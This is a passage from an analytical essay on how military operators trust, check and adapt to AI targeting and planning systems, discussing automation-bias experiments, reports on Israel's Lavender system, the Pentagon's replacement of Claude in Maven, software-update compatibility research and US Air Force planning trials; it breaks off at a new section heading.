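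The result is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. It comes from the largest of the military samples, and the participants belonged to an army that uses such systems in war. But in the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues used "aversion" to mean failing to follow correct AI advice, while the Israeli team measured it by comparing responses to AI and human sources. By the Israeli measure the cadets showed no aversion, since they switched their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst. The stakes may explain the difference. A cadet who mislabelled an aircraft harmed nobody, even in the story, whereas the Israeli participants had to imagine killing civilians.

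A preference for human sources doesn't show whether people trusted the AI too little. They may have trusted the human officers too much, or approved too many strikes from both. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, but there is no agreed answer to whether a strike is worth the expected harm, so researchers can't score participants' decisions as right or wrong. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a project to find out which source decision-makers defer to more, rather than whether they can tell a sound recommendation from a bad one.

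This also makes the effect of the extra information harder to interpret. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, describes the explanations as promoting "more thoughtful evaluations". If participants became more willing to approve well-supported strikes but stayed wary of weak ones, the explanations improved their judgement. But the explanations only made participants less cautious if they became more willing to approve every strike. To find out which happened, researchers would have to include some recommendations with a known flaw and see whether participants still caught the flaws.

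According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the article's tables also show that men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary were more likely to approve strikes. This is a second-hand summary, but it suggests that an unwise approval need not come from trusting the software, since someone who wants to strike may approve whatever the source of the advice.

### What people say about trusting AI

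Surveys can reach senior officers who would not sit through a test. Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment in the US military, a type of survey in which researchers describe hypothetical systems, vary several features at random, and see which ones change people's answers. Kahn and colleagues cite it alongside an earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, and summarise the work as showing that some military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of how it should be used and overseen.

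The West Point cadets gave similarly mixed answers. They were more likely than the civilians to agree that AI has many beneficial applications, but also more likely to call it dangerous. On balance, the cadets disagreed with the statement that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed with it.

An army should be glad to have officers who favour strict human oversight, but their views may not predict much about their behaviour. In the cadet study, participants' general trust in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. An officer can sincerely support strict oversight and still miss a wrong label at the end of a shift. Attitude surveys may be more useful for predicting which systems officers will want to buy, or how much checking they will demand from others.

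### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim that soldiers trust AI too much comes from journalism. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. According to the summary in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad in the early weeks of the war, and that an internal assessment found about one identification in ten to be wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

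If these figures were all correct, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and one officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A reviewer who approved every name would have caught none of the errors and only added delay. The figures don't show that the military attacked everyone on the list.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In JNS's *IDF rejects 'NAZA' claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*, it describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts, "not a database of targets approved to strike". A military source in JNS's *'No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm'* describes a longer process. Analysts compile the intelligence, and an intelligence officer verifies it. Planners prepare the strike, legal advisers review it, and a commander approves it, rejects it or sends it back. Someone who spent 20 seconds on a name might have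 seen only the first of these steps.

The argument has grown since the release of *NAZA* in 2026, a documentary in which 24 anonymous Israeli military insiders describe the bombing of Gaza. The military says that such witnesses often saw only the early stages and could mistake a preliminary estimate for a final decision. The film-makers reply that some of their sources took part in final authorisations, and say they checked testimony against classified documents, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026). The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticises the film for including no independent verification. It adds that the 24 witnesses speak about many subjects, so their number doesn't show how many of them support any one claim.

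Kahn and colleagues partly agree with the military. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, they write that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept.

No public record shows how long reviewers typically took at each stage or how many wrong identifications they caught. At least one officer says he worked this way, but his testimony is weak evidence of how common this was. The military's description of its procedures doesn't settle that either, since a five-stage review can still be cursory at every stage.

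Even if the 20-second reviews were routine, "automation bias" might be the wrong name for them, because an officer whose superiors ordered a quick check may not be overestimating the software. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that an organisation is at fault if its standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. The officer who called himself a stamp of approval seems to have understood how weak the check was, so teaching him about cognitive bias would have done little to protect the people on the list.

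This may partly explain why Israeli personnel were wary of AI in an experiment while Israeli officers reported approving its suggestions with little scrutiny in war. Participants in the experiment knew that researchers were studying them, and no commander was waiting for more targets. More simply, both findings can be true because a person can approve AI recommendations less often than human ones and still approve most of them after a glance.

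Ben Daniel (2026) raises a concern other than trust in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. He argues that when an army can generate targets by the thousand and approve them in seconds, a human signature on each one reveals very little about who is being killed or why. His article is a polemic against Israel's conduct of the war, but Shereshevsky, who found no automation bias, has a related concern. Armies have often left lawful targets alone, sometimes because they couldn't find or strike them all. If software finds fifty a day, the destruction could be far greater than before even if reviewers judge each target correctly. Shereshevsky's argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether an army without such software would have shown more restraint.

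### Why one session can't show what happens over months

The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, while a target reviewer may use one program for six months. A short experiment can't reproduce that experience, partly because of how often the advice in an experiment has to be wrong.

Researchers who have only a few minutes with each person need frequent AI errors to record enough cases of automation bias. In the cadet study, the AI was wrong about half the time. If it had been wrong 2% of the time, which is closer to the error rate of a system an army would keep, about 10 of the 524 expected trials would have contained wrong advice. At the cadets' estimated rate of 8.3%, the whole study would have recorded about one case of automation bias, too few for any comparison.

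But frequent errors may also keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A short experiment with frequent errors may therefore understate automation bias. Ten rounds capture only first impressions, and these could also be biased the other way, because people may distrust an unfamiliar system at first and relax once it has been right for a few weeks.

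To find out whether experience changes how much people trust a system, researchers have to test the same people repeatedly. Comparing novices with experienced users can mislead, because people who dislike the system may avoid it or move to another job. The experienced users who remain could be the ones who trusted it from the start.

They would also need cases with known answers, since reviewers seldom learn what happened to a target they rejected. A unit could plant wrong recommendations in a training copy of the software and calculate *H* and *F* for each reviewer every month. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors in a month, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so a slow decline would be hard to detect. With 20 reviewers and 400 planted errors, the margin of error for the group would shrink to about four percentage points, ignoring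 differences between reviewers. The planted errors would have to be rare among the ordinary cases, because a reviewer who expects one on every screen will check more carefully than usual.

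## How do operators learn a system's limits when the system keeps changing?

When a unit tests its reviewers every month with planted errors, the software may change between tests. A reviewer who caught 80% of the errors in May and 60% in June may have become careless, or may still be looking for mistakes that the May version made and the June version doesn't.

### Knowing where software fails

An analyst's mental model of how software fails can be as crude as "it's right nine times out of ten", which doesn't help the analyst decide which labels to doubt. A more useful model separates the cases, so that the analyst trusts labels on open roads, for example, but checks those near quarries. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a user's mental model this way, as a rule that divides cases into those where the user trusts the AI and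 those where the user doesn't.

The error-correction rule described earlier roughly shows how the single number moves. Suppose a new analyst starts at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.1. After 20 correct labels in a row, the estimate is 0.94. The first visible error cuts it to 0.85, and it takes nine more correct labels to return to 0.94.

The conclusion an analyst draws from an error matters more than how far their trust drops. After finding that the software has labelled a crane as a launcher, one analyst might trust every label a little less, a second might start checking vehicles near quarries, and a third might put the error down to bad luck. The second has learned the most if the software often mislabels vehicles near quarries, but one error isn't enough to show that it does.

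Evidence on how trust changes over weeks is thin and comes from civilians. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people through 182 conversations with language models over two weeks and had them rate the answers again an average of about 44 hours later. It reports that, of all the ratings, trust showed the clearest systematic change. People revised their ratings after running the code, trying the recipe or checking the answer against another source. Eight people are too few to estimate the usual size of such changes, but their reasons fit what psychologists say about outcome feedback. No study appears to have followed soldiers through the first visible error of a system they use at work.

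### How a better model can make a team worse

Suppose an analyst handles 100 vehicles a day, of which 10 are near quarries and 6 are in railway yards. (The numbers are invented.) The old software mislabels every vehicle near a quarry and gets the other 90 right. The analyst has learned this and checks the 10 quarry vehicles by hand, always correctly, so together they get all 100 right.

An update then corrects the quarry errors but mislabels all six vehicles in the railway yards. The software's own score rises to 94, but the joint score falls to 94 because the analyst keeps checking quarries and accepts the labels in the railway yards. A different update might have mislabelled six of the ten quarry vehicles and nothing else. The software would also have scored 94, but the analyst would have caught every error by checking quarries as before.

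| | Software alone | Analyst and software | Checks by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version** | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| **Update that still fails only near quarries** | 94 | 100 | 10 |
| **Update that fails in railway yards, at first** | 94 | 94 | 10 |
| **The same update, once the analyst has learned** | 94 | 100 | 6 |

The railway-yard update is the better one in the end, because the analyst has fewer vehicles to check. But until the analyst finds out about the change, six labels a day are wrong. An analyst who had always accepted every label would have gone from 90 correct labels a day to 94 overnight. The update therefore hurts only people who had learned something about the old version, so a trial with new users would not reveal the problem.

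Bansal and colleagues tested this with workers from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The workers had to decide whether objects on a virtual assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The researchers had assigned the true answers at random, so workers could not get better at the task itself. They could only learn to recognize the cases Marvin got wrong, for example objects that were both blue and square. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could instead press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

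Marvin, the AI in the experiment, was right 80% of the time for the first 75 objects and 85% for the next 75. For one group, its errors stayed in the same region. A second group got an update that introduced no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. A third group got an update that made Marvin fail in new places. The update without new errors raised performance, but the third group did worse than workers whose Marvin had never improved. Performance in the game dipped after the update and then stabilised as workers learned the new pattern.

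The payments help to explain the result. A worker who knew exactly when to trust the old Marvin earned 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. One who knew the new Marvin equally well could earn 3.4 cents, so the improvement was worth at most 0.2 cents per object. If all the new errors had fallen where workers used to trust Marvin, the earnings of a worker who didn't adjust would have fallen to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. With a smaller penalty for errors, the same update might have done little harm or even helped.

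The Mechanical Turk workers learned after every object whether they had been right. Target reviewers often never find out, so they could take far longer to notice a change in the system. But reviewers know something about vehicles, so they may spot a wrong label that the Mechanical Turk workers could not.

Developers can measure the problem before they release an update. Bansal and colleagues define a *compatibility score*:

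C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In the example, the railway-yard update keeps 84 of the old version's 90 correct answers, so its compatibility score, C, is 84/90, or 0.93. The researchers then trained pairs of ordinary classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The first of each pair learned from 200 examples and the second from 5,000. The second always ranked cases better by a standard measure, but the compatibility scores were low, from 0.40 to 0.76. Few developers would release a classifier trained on 200 examples, so real updates may be less disruptive.

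A developer can also train the new version to avoid new errors by adding an extra penalty whenever it gets a case wrong that the old version got right. A heavy penalty makes the new version less accurate overall, but the researchers found they could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy. An army would need its supplier to do this and would have to give the supplier realistic cases to train on.

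### Do language models fail in new places too?

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared six pairs of old and new versions of small language models. In every pair, the new version was more accurate on average, by 4 to 29 percentage points. But each update also made some right answers wrong. For example, one new version named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, where the old version had named the blue whale. In five of the pairs, the old version had solved 121 to 296 problems in one set of programming exercises, and the new version failed on 17 to 40 of these.

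An operator can't always use a system's confidence before an update to predict which answers the update will break. Sheng and Lu found no warning sign that worked for every task and every update. On multiple-choice questions, the new errors did cluster where the old version had been least confident, but the link was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version, which helps only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. This produced a clear gain in one of the three cases they describe in detail.

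The models were far smaller than current commercial ones, and the researchers did not let them reason at length before answering. The study also had no human participants. It shows that language-model updates can create the conditions that hurt Bansal's workers, but it does not show that a planning staff would do worse after an update.

There is some evidence that people explore a new language model instead of assuming it works like the old one. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analysed logs from a public service that first offered GPT-3.5 and later added GPT-4. By their last sessions with GPT-3.5, users had settled into a way of writing requests. When they moved to GPT-4, their writing changed about as much as it does in a typical user's first sessions. But these users had chosen to switch. An officer whose system is updated without any visible change may have no reason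 to explore. A change in how people phrase requests also doesn't show that they have learned where the new model fails.

### The Pentagon replaces Claude

In early 2026, the Pentagon began to replace Claude, a language model that its staff were using in a war. Until shortly before then, Claude's developer, Anthropic, had supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, by Manson and Eastland, reports that Claude was installed in Maven and that people familiar with the matter called it central to operations against Iran.

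Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". Talks failed, and on 5 March the Pentagon announced that it had formally told Anthropic that the company and its products were a supply-chain risk. President Trump had already given the military six months to phase Claude out, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that removing Claude was difficult. "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop," he said, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

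The best public account of progress comes from Michael himself, who told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the move was complete, that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That was already slightly past the six months. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to the headline of Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed since then that the last 10% has moved.

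Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He was defending his department's decision, but there is no particular reason to doubt that users liked the new models. However, users can like a model without knowing when it is wrong. They can notice its speed on the first day, but may need months to discover that it tends to merge two similarly named villages in a summary.

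Operators also seem to have started with little tested knowledge of Claude. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that Anthropic had not validated the model for compiling target lists, which an official at the company called its chief worry. The company also couldn't see how the military was using its tools. A former senior military official guessed that AI companies had at most one or two people on site to help users, and said the process was "almost becoming a journey of discovery for the government". If so, operators learned much of what they knew about Claude's failures by using it, and some of that knowledge lost its value when Claude was removed.

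Operators kept some of what they had learned when Claude was removed from Maven. Claude handled language, so removing it may not have changed the image software that marks trucks. An analyst who knew which informants exaggerate or which roads flood still knew that afterwards. Some habits, such as opening the original report before trusting a summary, are useful with any model, so an army that expects to change suppliers has good reason to teach them first.

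The Pentagon now wants several suppliers at once. Michael called it a mistake to have depended on a single model, whoever made it, because the lead in the industry changes "every month" or even every week. This is a strong argument about supply. An army with several models can drop one without stopping work, and staff can put the same question to two of them and look more closely when the answers differ. (If the answers agree, both may still be wrong for the same reason.)

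But operators need a new mental model for each version of the software, and frequent releases leave less time to build it. At the error rates worked out earlier for the better software, a reviewer who got a new version every 30 days would see only about one in ten kinds of error before the next one arrived. An army can choose to update less often, but it would then use a weaker model for longer. It could also keep a few hundred old cases with known answers, run each new version on them before release, and give operators a list of the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The list would at least show planners where their old habits had become dangerous.

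One official told Vincent that staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly "to force that learning". The rule gives staff plenty of exposure to the tools, but they will learn where a model fails only if someone also checks its output.

### Snow, new cameras and an enemy who adapts

A system can also start failing in new situations when its software hasn't changed. A model trained on summer images may be used in snow, or a unit may fit its drones with a different camera. To the operator, this resembles a software update that introduces new failures, but there is no release date to prompt anyone to check for them. Operators may notice such a change before developers do because they know, for example, when it has snowed.

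An enemy creates a harder problem by deciding which cases the software has to handle. In the example above, the old software failed on all vehicles near quarries, but only 10 of the 100 vehicles were there. If the enemy learns this and moves vehicles until 50 of the 100 are near quarries, the software's score falls from 90 to 50. An analyst who checks quarries by hand will still catch every error, but has five times as many vehicles to check.

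A cleverer enemy would study the analyst as well. If analysts check what the system flags in quarries but trust what it flags on open roads, an open road is the best place for a decoy. The enemy might also leave the system alone for several weeks so that its users come to trust it. The enemy gets better feedback than the analyst, too. It knows which of its trucks were launchers and sees which were struck, so it can identify every launcher that a reviewer wrongly rejected.

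Public experiments on how operators cope with an enemy who deceives their AI are hard to find, so this analysis rests on reasoning from the structure of the problem. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda from the US Army Research Laboratory, suggests that future headquarters may have "human deception checkers" who validate incoming data, but it doesn't describe how they would work. A checker would presumably need a second source that the enemy can't easily manipulate along with the first, because the same plywood decoy launcher can fool two cameras.

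### Co-learning: the person and the AI both change

So far, people have had to adjust to software that someone else changed. In *co-learning*, the person and the AI system each change in response to the other. For example, an analyst who learns that the software mistakes cranes for launchers would also correct the software, which would then make that mistake less often.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes a model with four parts. *Adjustable autonomy* means the AI's authority to act rises and falls with the situation. *Multi-layered control* adds human review as that authority grows. In *bidirectional feedback*, the AI explains its reasoning and uncertainty, and people correct it. In *collaborative decision-making*, proposals come with reasons and a level of confidence.

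The researchers turned this into equations and used them to simulate a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, which might also cut off hospitals. The planners had to judge whether the expected civilian harm was proportionate to the military advantage. Human expertise and trust rose for half an hour, then trust collapsed and the AI abruptly lost its authority. The proportionality score was positive for only 44% of the simulated hour, so the planners would have had to delay, change or abandon the attack.

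No people took part. Maathuis and Cools count it in the model's favour that it reproduces what military doctrine would lead one to expect, but they had written those expectations into the equations. The equation for the AI's authority shows how much depends on such choices:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

The exercise began with trust at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. This gives 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, which is positive, so authority rises. The researchers intended authority to fall whenever uncertainty jumps. But even with uncertainty at 1, apparently the top of the scale, the result is still slightly above zero, so authority would keep rising until trust or shared awareness also fell.

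A more important gap here is that their equation for human learning has no term for practice. Expertise grows with feedback from the AI and shrinks with mental workload, so the model can't represent an operator losing a skill because the AI does the work.

In a 2025 study, Karel van den Bosch and other Dutch researchers paired people with a robot on a search-and-rescue task that included exercises meant to encourage co-learning. According to Maathuis and Cools's brief summary, the exercises could improve people's understanding of their partner but didn't necessarily improve the team's performance. Bansal's workers benefited from understanding Marvin because they could press a button and get the right answer. But an operator with no second source and no time may gain nothing from realising that the software is probably wrong about a truck.

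In the Army Research Laboratory's more ambitious agenda, Madison and colleagues want planning systems that staff can instruct, correct and rate while they work, and that keep a headquarters' accumulated knowledge when officers move to other jobs. They acknowledge that most existing methods learn from one person, or treat many people's feedback as if it came from one, while a real staff contains people who disagree and whose biases change over time. The agenda is a research plan with no results yet. The laboratory expects small applications within about five years and advanced ones by 2040.

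Training research shows a similar gap. *Advancing Expertise Development Through Adaptive Human-AI Training* (Johnson, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of training systems that adjust to the learner. The systems helped beginners most and advanced learners least, and few of the studies followed learners past the first sessions. The paper also proposes a loop in which person and machine keep learning from each other, but this is still a concept.

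### When approvals become training data

Some soldiers already change the AI they supervise, as when Army Cyber Command teams have their agents retrained. Retraining helps if the soldiers' judgements are right, but they make many of them after seeing the AI's recommendation. If developers treat each approval as a correct answer, they train the AI on judgements it has influenced.

Suppose software flags 100 trucks as launchers, but 10 of them are cranes. The reviewer rejects four of the cranes and approves everything else. The log shows 96 approvals out of 100, although only 90 of the trucks were launchers. Developers then train a new version on the log, and it stops flagging cranes like the four the reviewer rejected. In similar traffic, the new version flags 96 trucks, and the reviewer approves them all.

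The software has improved, from 90% right to about 94%. But the log now shows perfect agreement, and the six remaining cranes are the kind this reviewer can't recognise. Further training on the same log would raise the software's confidence scores for them, and higher scores on the screen might persuade the next reviewer too.

Wrong rejections could do more lasting damage. A system that preserves a headquarters' knowledge when officers leave will also preserve their errors. The reviewer in the earlier example, who rejects every vehicle near a quarry, would teach the software to stop flagging vehicles there. The reviewer's successor, who has no such habit, would never see a launcher there and so couldn't correct the mistake.

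Reviewers can also reject a target for different reasons. If the software labels a truck as a launcher, a reviewer may reject it because it is a crane, or because it is a launcher parked beside a school. If the log records only the rejection, the software may wrongly learn not to identify launchers beside schools. Johnson found that few training systems record why a person made a decision, information needed to tell these cases apart.

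No published study appears to have measured this effect in a military system. The main precaution is to keep approvals separate from confirmed facts. Developers could train the vehicle-recognition software only on trucks that someone later identified from wreckage, a closer photograph or a site visit, and could include a random sample of trucks that the software never flagged. This would leave them with far fewer examples.

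## Does AI make a headquarters better or worse at adapting?

Retraining can change the software, but an army also has to change what its units do. A headquarters can fail to adapt even when many of its staff have noticed a problem. The US Army, for example, received reports of Patriot's near misses in 1991 and took no action. A headquarters can also adapt when most of its staff have learned little, provided someone records what went wrong and the commander changes the plan. AI might help by giving a staff more options and more time.

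### Plans in under a minute

In autumn 2025, the US Air Force tested planning software against military operators in Las Vegas. The trial, DASH-3, was the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled Navy ship as it drifted. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the software.

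Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official account. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans counted as "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid by that measure.

That compares the best tool with typical people. Suppose six equally good tools each produce valid plans 85% of the time, and judges score 20 plans from each. The highest of the six scores will average about 94% through luck alone. Luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but an army that buys the best tool, as it naturally would, should expect a somewhat lower score on the next set of problems.

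Henley doesn't say who judged the plans, how many they scored or what a plan had to do to pass. War on the Rocks says the phrase means roughly that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan could pass that test and still be what the enemy expects.

The conditions also favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the trial, described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the operators under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people often forgot or misremembered the details. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. In a war, someone might have to repeat that work whenever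 the situation changed, and the time of under a minute doesn't appear to include it. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

DASH-2, held that summer, better shows the mistakes human planners have to catch. Developers had two weeks to build tools that matched aircraft and weapons to targets. The software generated 10 plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). An official release carried by Air University put the software's accuracy on a par with people's, but Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of its plans were completely viable. Both can be true, since people's plans fail too. In one example Claude gave, reported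 in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A planner who knows the weapon would spot this, but others could easily approve the plan.

The release also says that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output.

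Henley argues that having many plans helps a force adapt, because a commander whose first plan fails already has others. This helps if the plans fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three plans has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases. But if all three need a clear sky, and it's cloudy 30% of the time, all three fail in 30% of cases. Adding seven more plans that need a clear sky wouldn't reduce that. In DASH-3, the organisers added the effects of weather by hand, for example by closing an airfield, so the 97% figure is little evidence that the software had improved at handling cloud.

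The Air Force has continued the trials, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results from a larger one in May 2026 showed much faster decisions, though the analysis wasn't finished. The published scores from DASH-2 and DASH-3 measure how quickly crews produced plans and how good those plans were. To measure adaptation, the Air Force could secretly change the enemy's behaviour halfway through the hour, then time how long each crew takes to notice and produce a plan that works.

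### Did 20 people really match 2,000?

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, helped develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used Maven to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the earlier one "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

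Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The paper is mainly about how the corps built the system, and Probasco considered the details of its use unsuitable for publication. She compares a headcount of 2,000 for the Iraq cell with one of 20 for Maven, but doesn't give the number of targets, the time spent on each or the error rate. She is also comparing a war with exercises, and the headcounts may not cover the same jobs. The 2,000 could include people who supported the Iraq cell from outside, and the 20 could leave out the engineers who kept Maven running.

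Pfaff, who observed the corps' experiments over four years, cites the same paper but writes only that the work had previously required "significantly more people". Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has described a smaller saving on a different task. He said Maven let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing The Economist. Maven probably saves a great deal of labour, but nobody has publicly shown that it saves 99%.

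Much of the saving seems to come from collecting data. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes him, along with a Pentagon official who says people used to move targets by hand between eight or nine systems. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

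### More decisions or more checking?

A headquarters could use the time AI saves to examine each target more carefully or to handle more targets. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope firing units will use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people split these decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Pfaff argues that a force gains its advantage by adapting faster than the enemy, and that deciding faster isn't enough. The earlier formula for how long a reviewer waits to see a given kind of error, k / (N × e × f), shows why. Suppose the staff have time to find out what happened in only M of the N approvals a day, chosen at random. The share of errors that come to light, f, is then M/N, and N cancels out:

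average wait = k / (M × e)

If M stays the same, making more decisions doesn't help the staff discover their errors any sooner, and they make more errors in the meantime. The table uses the same invented figures as before, with ten kinds of error (k) and 2% of approvals wrong (e).

| | Approvals a day | Results checked a day | Average wait to discover one kind of error | Errors of that kind by then, on average |
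|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the software** | 100 | 20 | 25 days | 5 |
| **Saved time goes to more decisions** | 1,000 | 20 | 25 days | 50 |
| **Saved time goes to checking results** | 100 | 100 | 5 days | 1 |

The calculation assumes that every check reveals the truth, which is optimistic in a war. Making more decisions may still be the right choice. If the enemy has 300 launchers ready to fire tonight, a staff that handles only 100 targets and carefully studies the results may lose a city. A fast campaign might also end before the enemy can adapt. But a headquarters that always spends the time on more targets will be no better at noticing when its methods have stopped working.

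The war against Iran shows how much can happen before a headquarters examines a mistake. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. One was a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor (2026). Iran says the attack killed 168 children. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible (cited in Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

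Critics have blamed targeting errors in the war on too much reliance on AI. Public evidence doesn't establish whether Maven had any part in choosing the school, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on the system's performance. Whatever the cause, such a mistake is a reason to search the rest of the target list for buildings whose use has changed. The campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. At that pace, another 900 to 1,500 targets would be struck during a three-day search, unless commanders held back the doubtful ones.

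### Smaller staffs and spare expertise

War on the Rocks makes the best case for using AI to shrink a headquarters. A smaller staff needs less equipment, gives off fewer electronic signals and can spread out more easily. US Army planners are already redesigning command posts around these aims, drawing on what Ukrainian forces have learned about hiding and moving quickly to survive drones and long-range weapons. Being able to move in time may help a headquarters adapt more than planning brilliantly would.

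The drawback of a small staff is that fewer people can stand in for each other. Suppose a headquarters needs eight kinds of specialist, and each person has a 10% chance of being unavailable through injury, illness or a broken radio. With one specialist of each kind, the chance that at least one kind is missing is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With two of each kind, it falls to 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. This assumes that people become unavailable independently. A missile that hits the command post will probably injure both specialists of a kind if they work side by side, so some of the spares should be somewhere else.

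War on the Rocks replies that armies should mainly cut the jobs of people who produce information and keep those with the experience to challenge it. That would protect expertise at first, but junior staff work may be how officers gain that experience. Pfaff describes a similar problem from prehistory. The Natufian people found that a gazelle herd needed only a few males, so they hunted the largest males. The gazelles gradually became smaller, until the herd was not much use as food. An army could likewise rely on its experienced planners for years before noticing that it was no longer developing enough new ones.

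The essay suggests piloting smaller staff designs at one headquarters. A good pilot would remove a section chief without warning midway through an exercise to see who could take over.

### When every unit uses the same model

Replacing eight or nine systems with one can give every headquarters the same blind spots. If Maven fails to detect a new kind of launcher, a division, its neighbour and the corps above them may all miss it. An enemy who learns to fool one staff can then fool the others. Divisions that plan in different ways can also see which works best and copy it, but they lose that chance if they all accept the same top recommendation.

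Some uniformity is useful, though. Armies write doctrine partly so that units can predict what their neighbours will do. A shared model can also make corrections quicker to spread. If one headquarters discovers that a plywood decoy fools the software, developers can fix the flaw for everyone. With separate tools, each unit might have to discover the problem itself. A shared model may therefore help an army spread new solutions, although it may also make them harder to discover.

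Using several models is the obvious remedy, though comparing their plans won't reveal a mistake in data they share. The Air Force Research Laboratory has built software that lets competing companies' tools run in one test environment, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The government owns this software, which makes it easier to change suppliers. But if two tools read the same spreadsheet, and it lists a missile's range as 300 km when the true figure is 200 km, both may recommend a strike that can't reach the target.

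Armies can measure how much AI narrows military thinking. They could give the same problem to 20 staffs with AI and 20 without, then count how many distinct plans each group produced and how many of those plans still worked against an enemy who had seen the most common one.

### When the network fails

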